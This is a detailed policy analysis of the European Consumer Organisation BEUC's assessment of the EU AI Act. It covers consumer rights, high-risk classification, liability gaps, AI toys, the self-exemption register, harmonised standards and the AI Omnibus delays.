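# BEUC's assessment of the final EU AI Act and its implementation

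## What the AI Act gives consumers, and BEUC's first verdict

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the market, and deployers, who use such a system in their own work. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the bank is the deployer and the company that developed the software is the provider. The Act protects consumers mostly through these duties, though it also gives them a few rights directly.

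BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, judged the law from the consumer's side. Consumer groups from six countries founded it in 1962, and its initials stand for its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. According to BEUC's *Who we are*, it now represents 42 consumer organisations from 31 countries before the EU institutions. Its funding comes from its members, an EU grant and project work. As an advocate, BEUC can't be expected to weigh consumers' interests against the cost to business in its statements.

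### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act's requirements for an AI system depend on its use. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of the requirements concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as some medical devices. High-risk systems need risk assessment, logs and human oversight, according to the European Parliament's March 2024 press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

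Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many different services. Providers must document these models and respect copyright, and providers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them and report incidents. All other AI systems remain subject only to existing law. The European Commission tells companies that most systems carry no additional legal obligations.

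The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's record of the file. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans began to apply in February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models in August 2025.

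The EU amended the strict rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. The Commission proposed the amending law, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Omnibus postponed the rules to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for the products in Annex I. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), BEUC objected to the delay and to what it called "dangerous loopholes".

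### Two verdicts, three months apart

BEUC responded on the day of the December 2023 deal with *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). In it, BEUC's deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, concluded that "overall the measures to protect consumers are underwhelming". BEUC's main complaint was that the Act regulated AI-powered toys, virtual assistants and the models behind chatbots too lightly, and Pachl saw an "over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate". BEUC welcomed the ban on social scoring, the right to complain to an authority, collective redress (court action on behalf of many people harmed in the same way) and high-risk status for insurance.

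BEUC's tone was warmer by the time Parliament voted. EUbusiness' *EU Parliament adopts landmark AI law* (2024) quoted Pachl as saying that the EU was right to insist that such a powerful technology "needs guardrails", whatever its benefits. Pachl again singled out social scoring and collective redress, but did not repeat the word "underwhelming" or the list of gaps.

Parliament was voting on the deal reached in December, so the law itself cannot explain the change in BEUC's response. Pachl also did not withdraw any of the earlier criticism. In March BEUC was welcoming the existence of a law, whereas in December it had been comparing the deal with the law it wanted. Two sentences in a news report are weak evidence that BEUC changed its mind, and the December statement is a better guide to its view of the law's content.

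### What the welcomed protections cover

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans social scoring. The ban covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The European Parliament notes that the Council extended the ban to private actors during the negotiations. Without that change, the ban would have meant much less to consumers.

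This test still allows ordinary credit scoring, because a lender that looks at an applicant's repayment history is using financial data for a financial decision. Lowering her score because of her online contacts would be much harder to justify. The ban's reach between those cases depends on interpretation, and AlgorithmWatch pressed the Commission to recognise social scoring in employment, education, welfare, policing and migration.

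Scoring that remains legal can still be high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The legislators said such systems could repeat old patterns of discrimination or create new ones. A lender cannot avoid the high-risk classification by bundling the scoring with other functions, according to the law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*.

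BEUC's summary overstated the Act's coverage of insurance. Pachl said that "insurance using AI is considered high-risk", but Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not cover motor, home or travel insurance. The European Commission's published examples also place claims management in health insurance outside this entry, even though the outcome may affect what the customer gets from the policy. An AI system that helps to reject a health insurance claim therefore need not be high-risk.

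Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. The complainant need not have suffered harm, so BEUC's members can use the right themselves. But according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 does not guarantee the complainant a decision or a remedy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a complainant can go to court if the authority does nothing. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* also describes the Act's rights as limited compared with those in the GDPR.

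Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, which BEUC did not single out in 2023. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Other laws may restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

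The collective redress that Pachl praised both times comes from Article 110, a one-line amendment that adds the AI Act to the list of laws in the EU's Representative Actions Directive. Under that directive, approved bodies such as consumer organisations can sue traders on behalf of many people at once. They can ask a court to stop a practice or to order redress, including compensation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists 27 July 2026 as the date the provision starts to apply.

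Pachl described the right as open to consumers "harmed by the same AI system", but the law is narrower. Claimants must show that a trader infringed the Act, so harm from a system that complies with it does not qualify. The directive also provides a procedure without creating a new right to damages, so compensation must come from another rule of EU or national law.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a consumer loan. The bank's AI system gives her a poor score, and the bank turns her down. Because credit scoring is on the Annex III list, she can use Article 86 to ask the bank what part the score played and what the main elements of the refusal were. She might learn that the score was decisive and that two missed phone bills had lowered it. Article 86 does not entitle her to see the system's code, its technical documentation or other applicants' results for comparison,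 and it does not oblige the bank to reconsider.

Her position is weaker if the score came from a credit agency. The European Commission treats the agency's system as high-risk even when a different company uses the score, and it regards the agency as the deployer. Yet Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer". Read literally, that excludes her case, because the agency deployed the system but the bank made the decision, so she might have nobody to ask for an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice faced the same division of roles under the GDPR in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, and held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A court could interpret Article 86 similarly, though the wording makes that harder.

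Timing is a further obstacle. The final AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment postpones both the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk and the deployer's duty to tell people when it uses such a system on them. A bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain. Scoring systems already on the market by then fall under the high-risk regime only if their design later changes significantly, which could delay a consumer's right even longer.

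Other EU law protects her better for now. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have significant effects, and where it allows them she can usually insist that a human look at the case. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, will go further for borrowers. If automated processing played a part in the assessment, she will be able to ask the lender for an explanation, give her own view and request a review of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent right, so it may add little in consumer lending. It adds more when, for example, an employee at a life insurer approves a refusal that an AI system recommended, because the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not apply.

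She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. The authority may investigate the system, but it will not get her the loan. If the same system wrongly refused thousands of people, a consumer organisation could bring a collective action, provided it could prove an infringement. Most of the requirements that a credit-scoring system could infringe do not apply until December 2027.

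### The safety net and the missing liability rules

BEUC foresaw that the Act would not be enough on its own, and in December 2023 it called for product safety law, the GDPR and consumer law to serve as "an additional safety net". The GDPR protects people whenever a system processes their personal data, whatever its risk class. Product safety law requires a toy with a chatbot inside to be safe even if the AI Act places few requirements on the chatbot. Consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not an algorithm does it. The Act places no duties of its own on most AI systems, so for those systems these older laws are consumers' main protection. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* also supports a proposed Digital Fairness Act against unfair commercial practices online.

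The AI Act does not settle who pays when an AI system does damage. The legislators assumed that existing law did, writing in Recital 170 that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". The European Commission had been less sure in September 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. In an ordinary fault-based claim, the victim must prove the company's fault, the damage and a causal link between them, but the company holds much of the evidence about an AI system. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume the causal link unless the company rebutted it.

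On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that opposition from the United States may have played a part, but that prospects were already poor. The Parliament's committee for the internal market and consumer protection had called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

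BEUC and five other organisations, including Mozilla and ARTICLE19, protested in a letter of 7 April 2025. BEUC's *Joint letter* (2025) summarises their request for new liability rules and a fairer path to compensation. In the full text, which CDT Europe (2025) published, the signatories conceded that the proposal "could be improved" but wanted work on a replacement to begin immediately. They had a point about evidence, since neither a complaint under Article 85 nor an explanation under Article 86 gives a claimant the documents needed to prove fault.

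Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the withdrawal also hurts companies, because it leaves them with 27 national liability regimes. That is true, but the directive would have only partly solved this problem, because it set minimum rules on evidence and left national law on fault and damages largely in place.

The EU did adopt one liability reform, a new Product Liability Directive, in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes. It covers software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026, and victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. It compensates injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it could help a family whose child was hurt by a defective AI toy. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the woman whose bank refused her a loan would have to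 sue under national law or the GDPR and find most of the evidence herself.

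## Which AI systems escape the strict rules

Most of the AI Act's protections depend on whether a system counts as high-risk. The provider decides this before putting the system on the market, and a national authority may check the decision later. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) set out how the Commission interprets the rules. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but their examples show which systems the Commission would treat as high-risk.

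### The list and the product route

A system is high-risk if the provider intends it for a use on the Annex III list. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and essential services, and names particular uses within each. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents determine the intended use. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list.

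The Commission can add uses to the list by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. But Article 7, as reproduced in EdLaw's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, allows new uses only within the eight existing areas. None of them covers household products or shopping, so adding AI toys or virtual assistants as a class would take a new law.

The other route to high-risk status is through the product safety laws in Annex I, which also cover toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the law requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body) before the product goes on sale.

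A safety component is one that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of AI that saves energy by making a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This AI is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave them cold or with a higher bill. The Commission also expects most AI in washing machines, fridges and televisions to fall outside the definition, though smart door locks and child locks may qualify.

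### A talking toy

In December 2023 BEUC complained that the Act left AI toys and virtual assistants "basically unregulated", but in May 2026 it said it was "good news" that toys would remain in the Act. The two statements can be reconciled.

Suppose a company sells a stuffed bear that uses a language model to chat with small children. EU toy safety law is on the Annex I list, but the chat is meant to entertain, so the model has no safety function. Whether the strict rules apply probably depends on the harm a malfunction could cause. The Commission puts a music recommender in a connected toy outside those rules because a poor choice of song endangers nobody. But a bear that encourages a child to play with matches could injure the child. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as malfunctions and serious psychological trauma as harm to health. It also says that the danger must be more than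 theoretical, so the manufacturer could argue that its filters make such answers very unlikely.

The bear must also be a product that requires an outside check. Toy makers can often avoid that check by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request, but the bear can still be high-risk if they do. Recital 15 of the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation of November 2025, which the Commission quotes, says that the manufacturer's choice of procedure "should not affect the classification". In 2023, before that law, a manufacturer might have argued that the option of following standards kept its toy out of the high-risk class.

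BEUC's two positions are compatible, because the Act's strict rules cover some AI toys and not others. In 2023 BEUC wanted strict rules for AI toys in general, and in 2026 it defended the rules for toys whose AI affects safety. Its 2023 wording was still too sweeping, because Pachl said that AI toys "are not considered high-risk systems" although the product route already covered some of them. Every AI toy is also subject to the Article 5 ban on exploiting a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Article 50 also requires the bear to make clear that it is an AI, though a four-year-old may not understand what that means.

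### Emotion recognition and virtual assistants

If the bear also inferred sadness from a child's voice, it would normally be high-risk whatever its effect on safety, because Annex III lists emotion recognition. In 2023, BEUC called such systems invasive and inaccurate and found it "very worrying" that the Act still allowed them. The European Commission shares some of these doubts, noting in its draft that the systems have limited reliability and that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

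The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Emotion recognition used elsewhere will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. The Commission's examples include call-centre software that detects anger in a customer's voice and a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood. Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required deployers to tell people when they are exposed to such a system.

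The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or typing rhythm, a gap that BEUC's statement did not mention. A companion chatbot that infers from a user's messages that she is lonely falls outside the definition, though the inference may be just as intimate. The Commission confirms that text-based companions are not specifically classified as high-risk.

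BEUC's complaint about virtual assistants is stronger than its complaint about toys. A smart speaker is radio equipment, which Annex I covers, but manufacturers can generally assess the safety of such equipment themselves. The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that an outside check required solely for other reasons, such as radio interference, does not make a product high-risk. Few assistants are therefore likely to become high-risk through the product route.

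Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, could cover more AI assistants. According to the European Commission, a provider that presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything is deemed to intend the high-risk uses as well, unless it excludes them consistently in all its materials. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant screening job applicants. A provider that makes the exclusion clear can stay outside the high-risk rules. It would then have few duties under the Act beyond disclosing that the assistant is an AI, even if the assistant chooses which hotels or electricity tariffs a consumer sees.

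### The models behind the chatbots

BEUC's other objection in 2023 was that no independent third party would have to audit general-purpose models. BEUC read the law correctly, as neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires an outside audit. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, respect copyright, inform the companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, partly by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find and secure the models against theft and attack.

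The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, partly addresses the objection. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The companies appoint the evaluators, who test the model but do not audit the company's overall compliance.

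The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through an implementing act, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, but they are not bound by the code's promise of outside testing. Pachl's criticism that the law relies on companies' goodwill remains fair on this point.

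BEUC's *AI Omnibus*, which lists its demands for the April 2026 negotiations, mentions neither the code nor independent audits. The negotiations were mainly about other parts of the Act, so the omission does not show that BEUC had changed its mind.

### Self-exemption

Even if a system is on the Annex III list, its provider can exempt it from the strict rules by deciding under Article 6(3) that it poses no significant risk. This self-exemption requires the system to meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

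| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applications |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Replacing a grade without proper human review |
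| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal rules relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The Commission says that a provider whose system meets one of the conditions for exemption need not separately assess whether the system is risky, but it wants those conditions read narrowly. It would also assess connected modules as one system, so that a provider cannot split a decision tool into harmless-looking parts and exempt each one.

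Providers cannot exempt a listed system that profiles people, because such a system is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example their finances, health or reliability. Systems that score borrowers, price individuals' life insurance or rank job applicants all do this, so the rule covers many of the cases that matter most to consumers.

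The loophole is narrower than BEUC's account suggests, though it can still affect important decisions. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. But a busy official may rely on the summary, and the applicant could lose the benefit if the summary leaves out a diagnosis. The provider also decides whether its system profiles people and has to justify that decision only in its internal file.

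Some providers will conclude that Annex III does not cover their system, and so will have no exemption to register. The Commission's draft makes this easier for some lenders by treating premium credit cards and leisure or travel loans as non-essential services, and placing credit scoring solely for them outside Annex III. The Annex III entry on credit scoring contains no such limit, so a court might disagree.

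### The fight over the public register

A provider that exempts its system must document its reasons and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration duty. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) objected that registration was "the only transparency and accountability mechanism" attached to self-exemption. The provider's documented reasons go only to authorities, and only on request. Without the database, consumer groups and researchers could not see how often companies used the exemption, or in which sectors and countries.

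BEUC was right about transparency but overstated its case on accountability. Even without registration, authorities could have demanded the provider's documentation, reclassified the system and fined the provider if it had misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But an authority can hardly request documentation for a system it has never heard of, so the database also makes those powers more useful.

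The Commission based its case on administrative burden. The final Omnibus argues similarly that exempted systems pose no significant risk and that their registration should be simpler and more proportionate. BEUC replied that registration takes minimal extra effort because providers already have to write down their reasons for claiming the exemption, which is a convincing answer on burden. The claim that exempted systems pose no significant risk also assumes that providers have applied the exemption correctly, which the database helps outsiders check.

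Parliament and the Council both restored the duty, but the final law requires less information. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires providers to register the system's name, its intended purpose and the condition they rely on. The Omnibus deleted two items, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces from the original text: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the member states where the system is available. Readers of the database can now learn that a provider regards its system as "preparatory", but not why. They also can't compare how companies use the exemption across countries, which was one of BEUC's reasons for wanting the database. BEUC had asked in April for entries detailed enough for the public to check an exemption, but the final law doesn't require them. Both deleted items were short, so removing them can't have saved companies much work.

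### Toys stay, machinery goes

Annex I has two sections, and much of the 2026 negotiation was about which products belonged in each. AI in Section A products must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. Most of the Act does not apply to AI in Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU has to write comparable requirements into the law for each sector.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026. According to BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), that position would have removed many consumer products with AI from the high-risk category and could have excluded toys, smartwatches and medical devices from essential rules.

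There is a reasonable case for leaving products to sectoral law. Manufacturers already have to prove their products are safe, and a second law can mean duplicate paperwork and conflicting interpretations by different authorities. The Omnibus cites the risk of overlap and the specific nature of machinery as reasons for regulating machinery through sectoral law. Specialists in a product may also understand its dangers better than a general AI supervisor.

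BEUC responded jointly with the consumer standards body ANEC, CDT Europe and the children's rights group 5Rights. Their *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that sectoral laws mostly ignore AI-specific risks, so there was little duplication to remove. Legislators would have to add AI requirements to about twelve separate laws. The letter also warned that the new toy safety law relies on the AI Act as its main tool for managing AI risks, so removing toys from the Act would leave a gap in both laws. A recital in the Omnibus itself partly supports the signatories, since it describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them".

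The letter was less persuasive in warning that any change to the classification rules, "however limited", could create a major loophole. The Omnibus amended the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for convenience or better performance no longer qualifies, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. The Commission had interpreted the old definition in much the same way in its draft.

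Under the deal of 7 May, toys and medical devices stayed in Section A and machinery moved to Section B. BEUC regretted that machinery would be "exempt from higher scrutiny". That overstates the change, because the Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the Act's own rules for products. If the Commission meets that deadline, the AI that stops a robot lawnmower in front of a child should face requirements similar to those for AI in a toy. If it doesn't, there will be a period when machinery lacks these requirements. Consumers also lose the right to complain under Article 85 about high-risk AI in machinery, because that article does not apply to Section B products.

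BEUC's other worry was that the Commission could weaken the rules for the remaining products later. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI Act requirements where a sectoral law protects people equally well. These acts cannot reduce overall protection, and Parliament or the Council can block them. If the joint letter is right that sectoral laws offer no equivalent protection, the Commission should find little to limit. But the Commission will judge equivalence itself and must adopt the acts, so BEUC has reason to watch the drafts closely.

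### A new ban

The Omnibus also added to the Act's banned practices AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers video and audio too, as well as altering existing material to make it more explicit.

A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, such as a "nudification" app. The provider of a general image generator also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

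BEUC "cautiously" welcomed the idea of a ban in March. In April it asked for a careful assessment of side effects, because a broad ban might make open-source general-purpose models illegal. By June, BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) described the ban as a welcome and "long overdue" response to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. People had used Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children.

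BEUC did not explain the change in tone, but the final text addresses part of its concern. Under that text, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how a provider releases its system, including as open source. Developers who publish a model openly still face some uncertainty because they cannot recall downloaded copies and authorities have not yet shown which safeguards they will accept.

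The ban does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home therefore does not break the ban, and the victim has to rely on criminal law and on national rules protecting her privacy and image.

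## How companies prove compliance, and why the rules were delayed

A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Many of these requirements are broad. Article 13, for example, requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, but doesn't define how transparent that is. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, and their late arrival was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

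### From the law to a standard

The process begins when the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to the Commission, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

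A draft standard first goes to an "enquiry", when outsiders can comment, and then normally to a formal vote. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove that it doesn't.

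Standards are voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance in another way. It then has to defend its own interpretation of the law.

### Who checks the system

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, confirms that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, checks the technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, and verifies that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to review this documentation before the system goes on sale.

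Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do such checks, must assess the system.

AI in Annex I products goes through the check that the product's own safety law requires. If a medical device already needs an outside assessment, that assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements. A maker of toys with high-risk AI can use standards to avoid an outside check only if those standards also cover the AI requirements. Until such standards exist, a talking teddy bear with high-risk AI would need an outside check.

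The legislators defended self-assessment in Recital 125. Existing certifiers knew product safety but had little experience with the risks of AI, so the law limits outside checks at first. The Commission can later extend them to the rest of Annex III. Self-assessment is cheaper, and a provider knows its system better than an inspector does, but the provider loses sales if the system fails the assessment. Precise standards matter more under self-assessment because nobody else will question a provider's generous interpretation of them before the system reaches consumers.

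### What counts as bias

BEUC and its sister organisation ANEC objected to this arrangement before the Act was final. They commissioned a legal study from Hans Micklitz, a professor at the European University Institute. BEUC's *New study on the role of standards in EU digital policy legislation* (2023) summarises the concern that standards bodies lack the procedures and governance to decide questions such as what makes a bias "unwanted".

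ANEC and BEUC's *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) develops the argument. Its best example is Article 10 of the Commission's proposal, which required an "examination in view of possible biases" without defining bias. The standards bodies would have to define it, and the two organisations saw this as handing lawmaking to private bodies.

Choosing how to measure bias involves a value judgement that technical expertise alone can't settle. Suppose 80 of every 100 older loan applicants would repay, but only 60 of every 100 younger ones. A perfectly accurate system would approve exactly those people. It would look biased against the young under a standard that compared approval rates, but fair under one that compared error rates, because it makes no errors in either group.

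Article 10 of the final Act is somewhat more precise, referring to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This wording points the drafters towards discrimination law but doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a difference to accept, so ANEC and BEUC's objection still holds.

They also relied on the 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". Yet standards bodies hold the copyright and sell the texts. ANEC and BEUC wanted free access to them. The Court soon took a step towards this in March 2024, when it ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

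The Standardisation Governance Act that ANEC and BEUC proposed would amend the EU's general regulation on standards. It would:

- forbid harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values and fundamental rights;
- require a law to be precise before the Commission can base standards on it;
- create a board inside the Commission to check drafts against EU law;
- give consumer and other civil society groups more funding and the right to chair technical committees.

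The first of these would be hard to apply to the AI Act because, read strictly, it would rule out any standard on bias. Each provider would then decide for itself what bias means and assess its own system against that definition, which could be worse for consumers than a standard that ANEC helped to write. The proposal works only if legislators supply the missing definitions. For example, they could choose the measure of bias for credit scoring and leave the test methods to the standards bodies.

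### Who writes the standards

ANEC and BEUC also complained that most experts on standards committees come from industry. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a survey of JTC 21 begun in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

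That result is evidence against the complaint, but it isn't conclusive. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's membership list doesn't show who employs the experts. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay staff to attend every meeting. The Commission described industry's role as "central" because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the standards' main users.

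ANEC represents consumers on the committee and has experts in all the committee's working groups. It receives an average of €1.37 million a year in EU operating grants, but that has to cover its work on standards in every field.

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as proof of proper quality management under the Act, partly because that standard defines "risk" differently.

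The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of standards was meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency.

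The decision supports the Commission on supervision, but it concerns the Commission's conduct. BEUC's more basic objection is to the law, which left these questions to private bodies.

The critics have the better case on transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, noted the complaint that the public could not see the committee's agendas, minutes or composition. The Commission argues that the Court's ruling on access covers only standards cited in the Official Journal, because drafts have no legal effect. That is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it means the public can read a standard only after the committee has decided what counts as bias.

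### Why the EU stopped the clock

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request in May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a new one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a procedure in which a draft that passes the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are deferred to the next version. The Commission told the Ombudsman that any stakeholder could comment on drafts during the enquiry, but under the faster procedure a valid objection from a consumer group may come too late for the version that companies will use first.

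A month later the Commission proposed to "stop the clock". The rules for Annex III systems would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and the rules for Annex I products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Industry's argument that companies could not prepare without the standards has some force. A provider has to choose its data, tests and documentation long before a system goes on sale, and if it guesses wrong about the law, it may have to redo the work. Providers of biometric systems would have had particular difficulty, because without standards they need a notified body, and the European Parliament and Council cite late national arrangements for conformity assessment as a further reason for the delay. ANEC and BEUC's criticism that "bias"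 is too vague for a standards committee also supports industry's argument, since a small company working alone would face the same problem.

But the argument doesn't justify postponing everything. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant that it is using a high-risk system on her, yet the Omnibus delayed that duty too. The Commission could also have written "common specifications" itself, which Article 41 allows when standards are late. Companies that follow these get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write them at that stage, though it might issue guidance.

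BEUC opposed the delay and questioned industry's good faith. It said the companies asking for a pause were "mainly responsible" for holding up the standards, citing an open letter of 9 July 2025 from civil society groups, experts and some businesses.

To prove the charge, BEUC would have to show that particular companies both obstructed the drafting and lobbied for a pause, and the public evidence doesn't establish this. Companies had influence on the committee and a reason to welcome delay. But the drafters also started from a law that was still changing, and the Commission sent them back to fix substantial problems after its 2025 review. They work by consensus, which is slow even when everyone wants to finish. The minutes and affiliations that could show whether companies obstructed the drafting are not public, so the companies can't easily clear themselves either.

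BEUC also pointed out that industry was divided, citing the TIC Council, which represents certification companies. These companies have their own commercial interest, since they earn money from compliance checks.

### The new dates

The final Omnibus dropped the condition and set fixed dates.

| Rules | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
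| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

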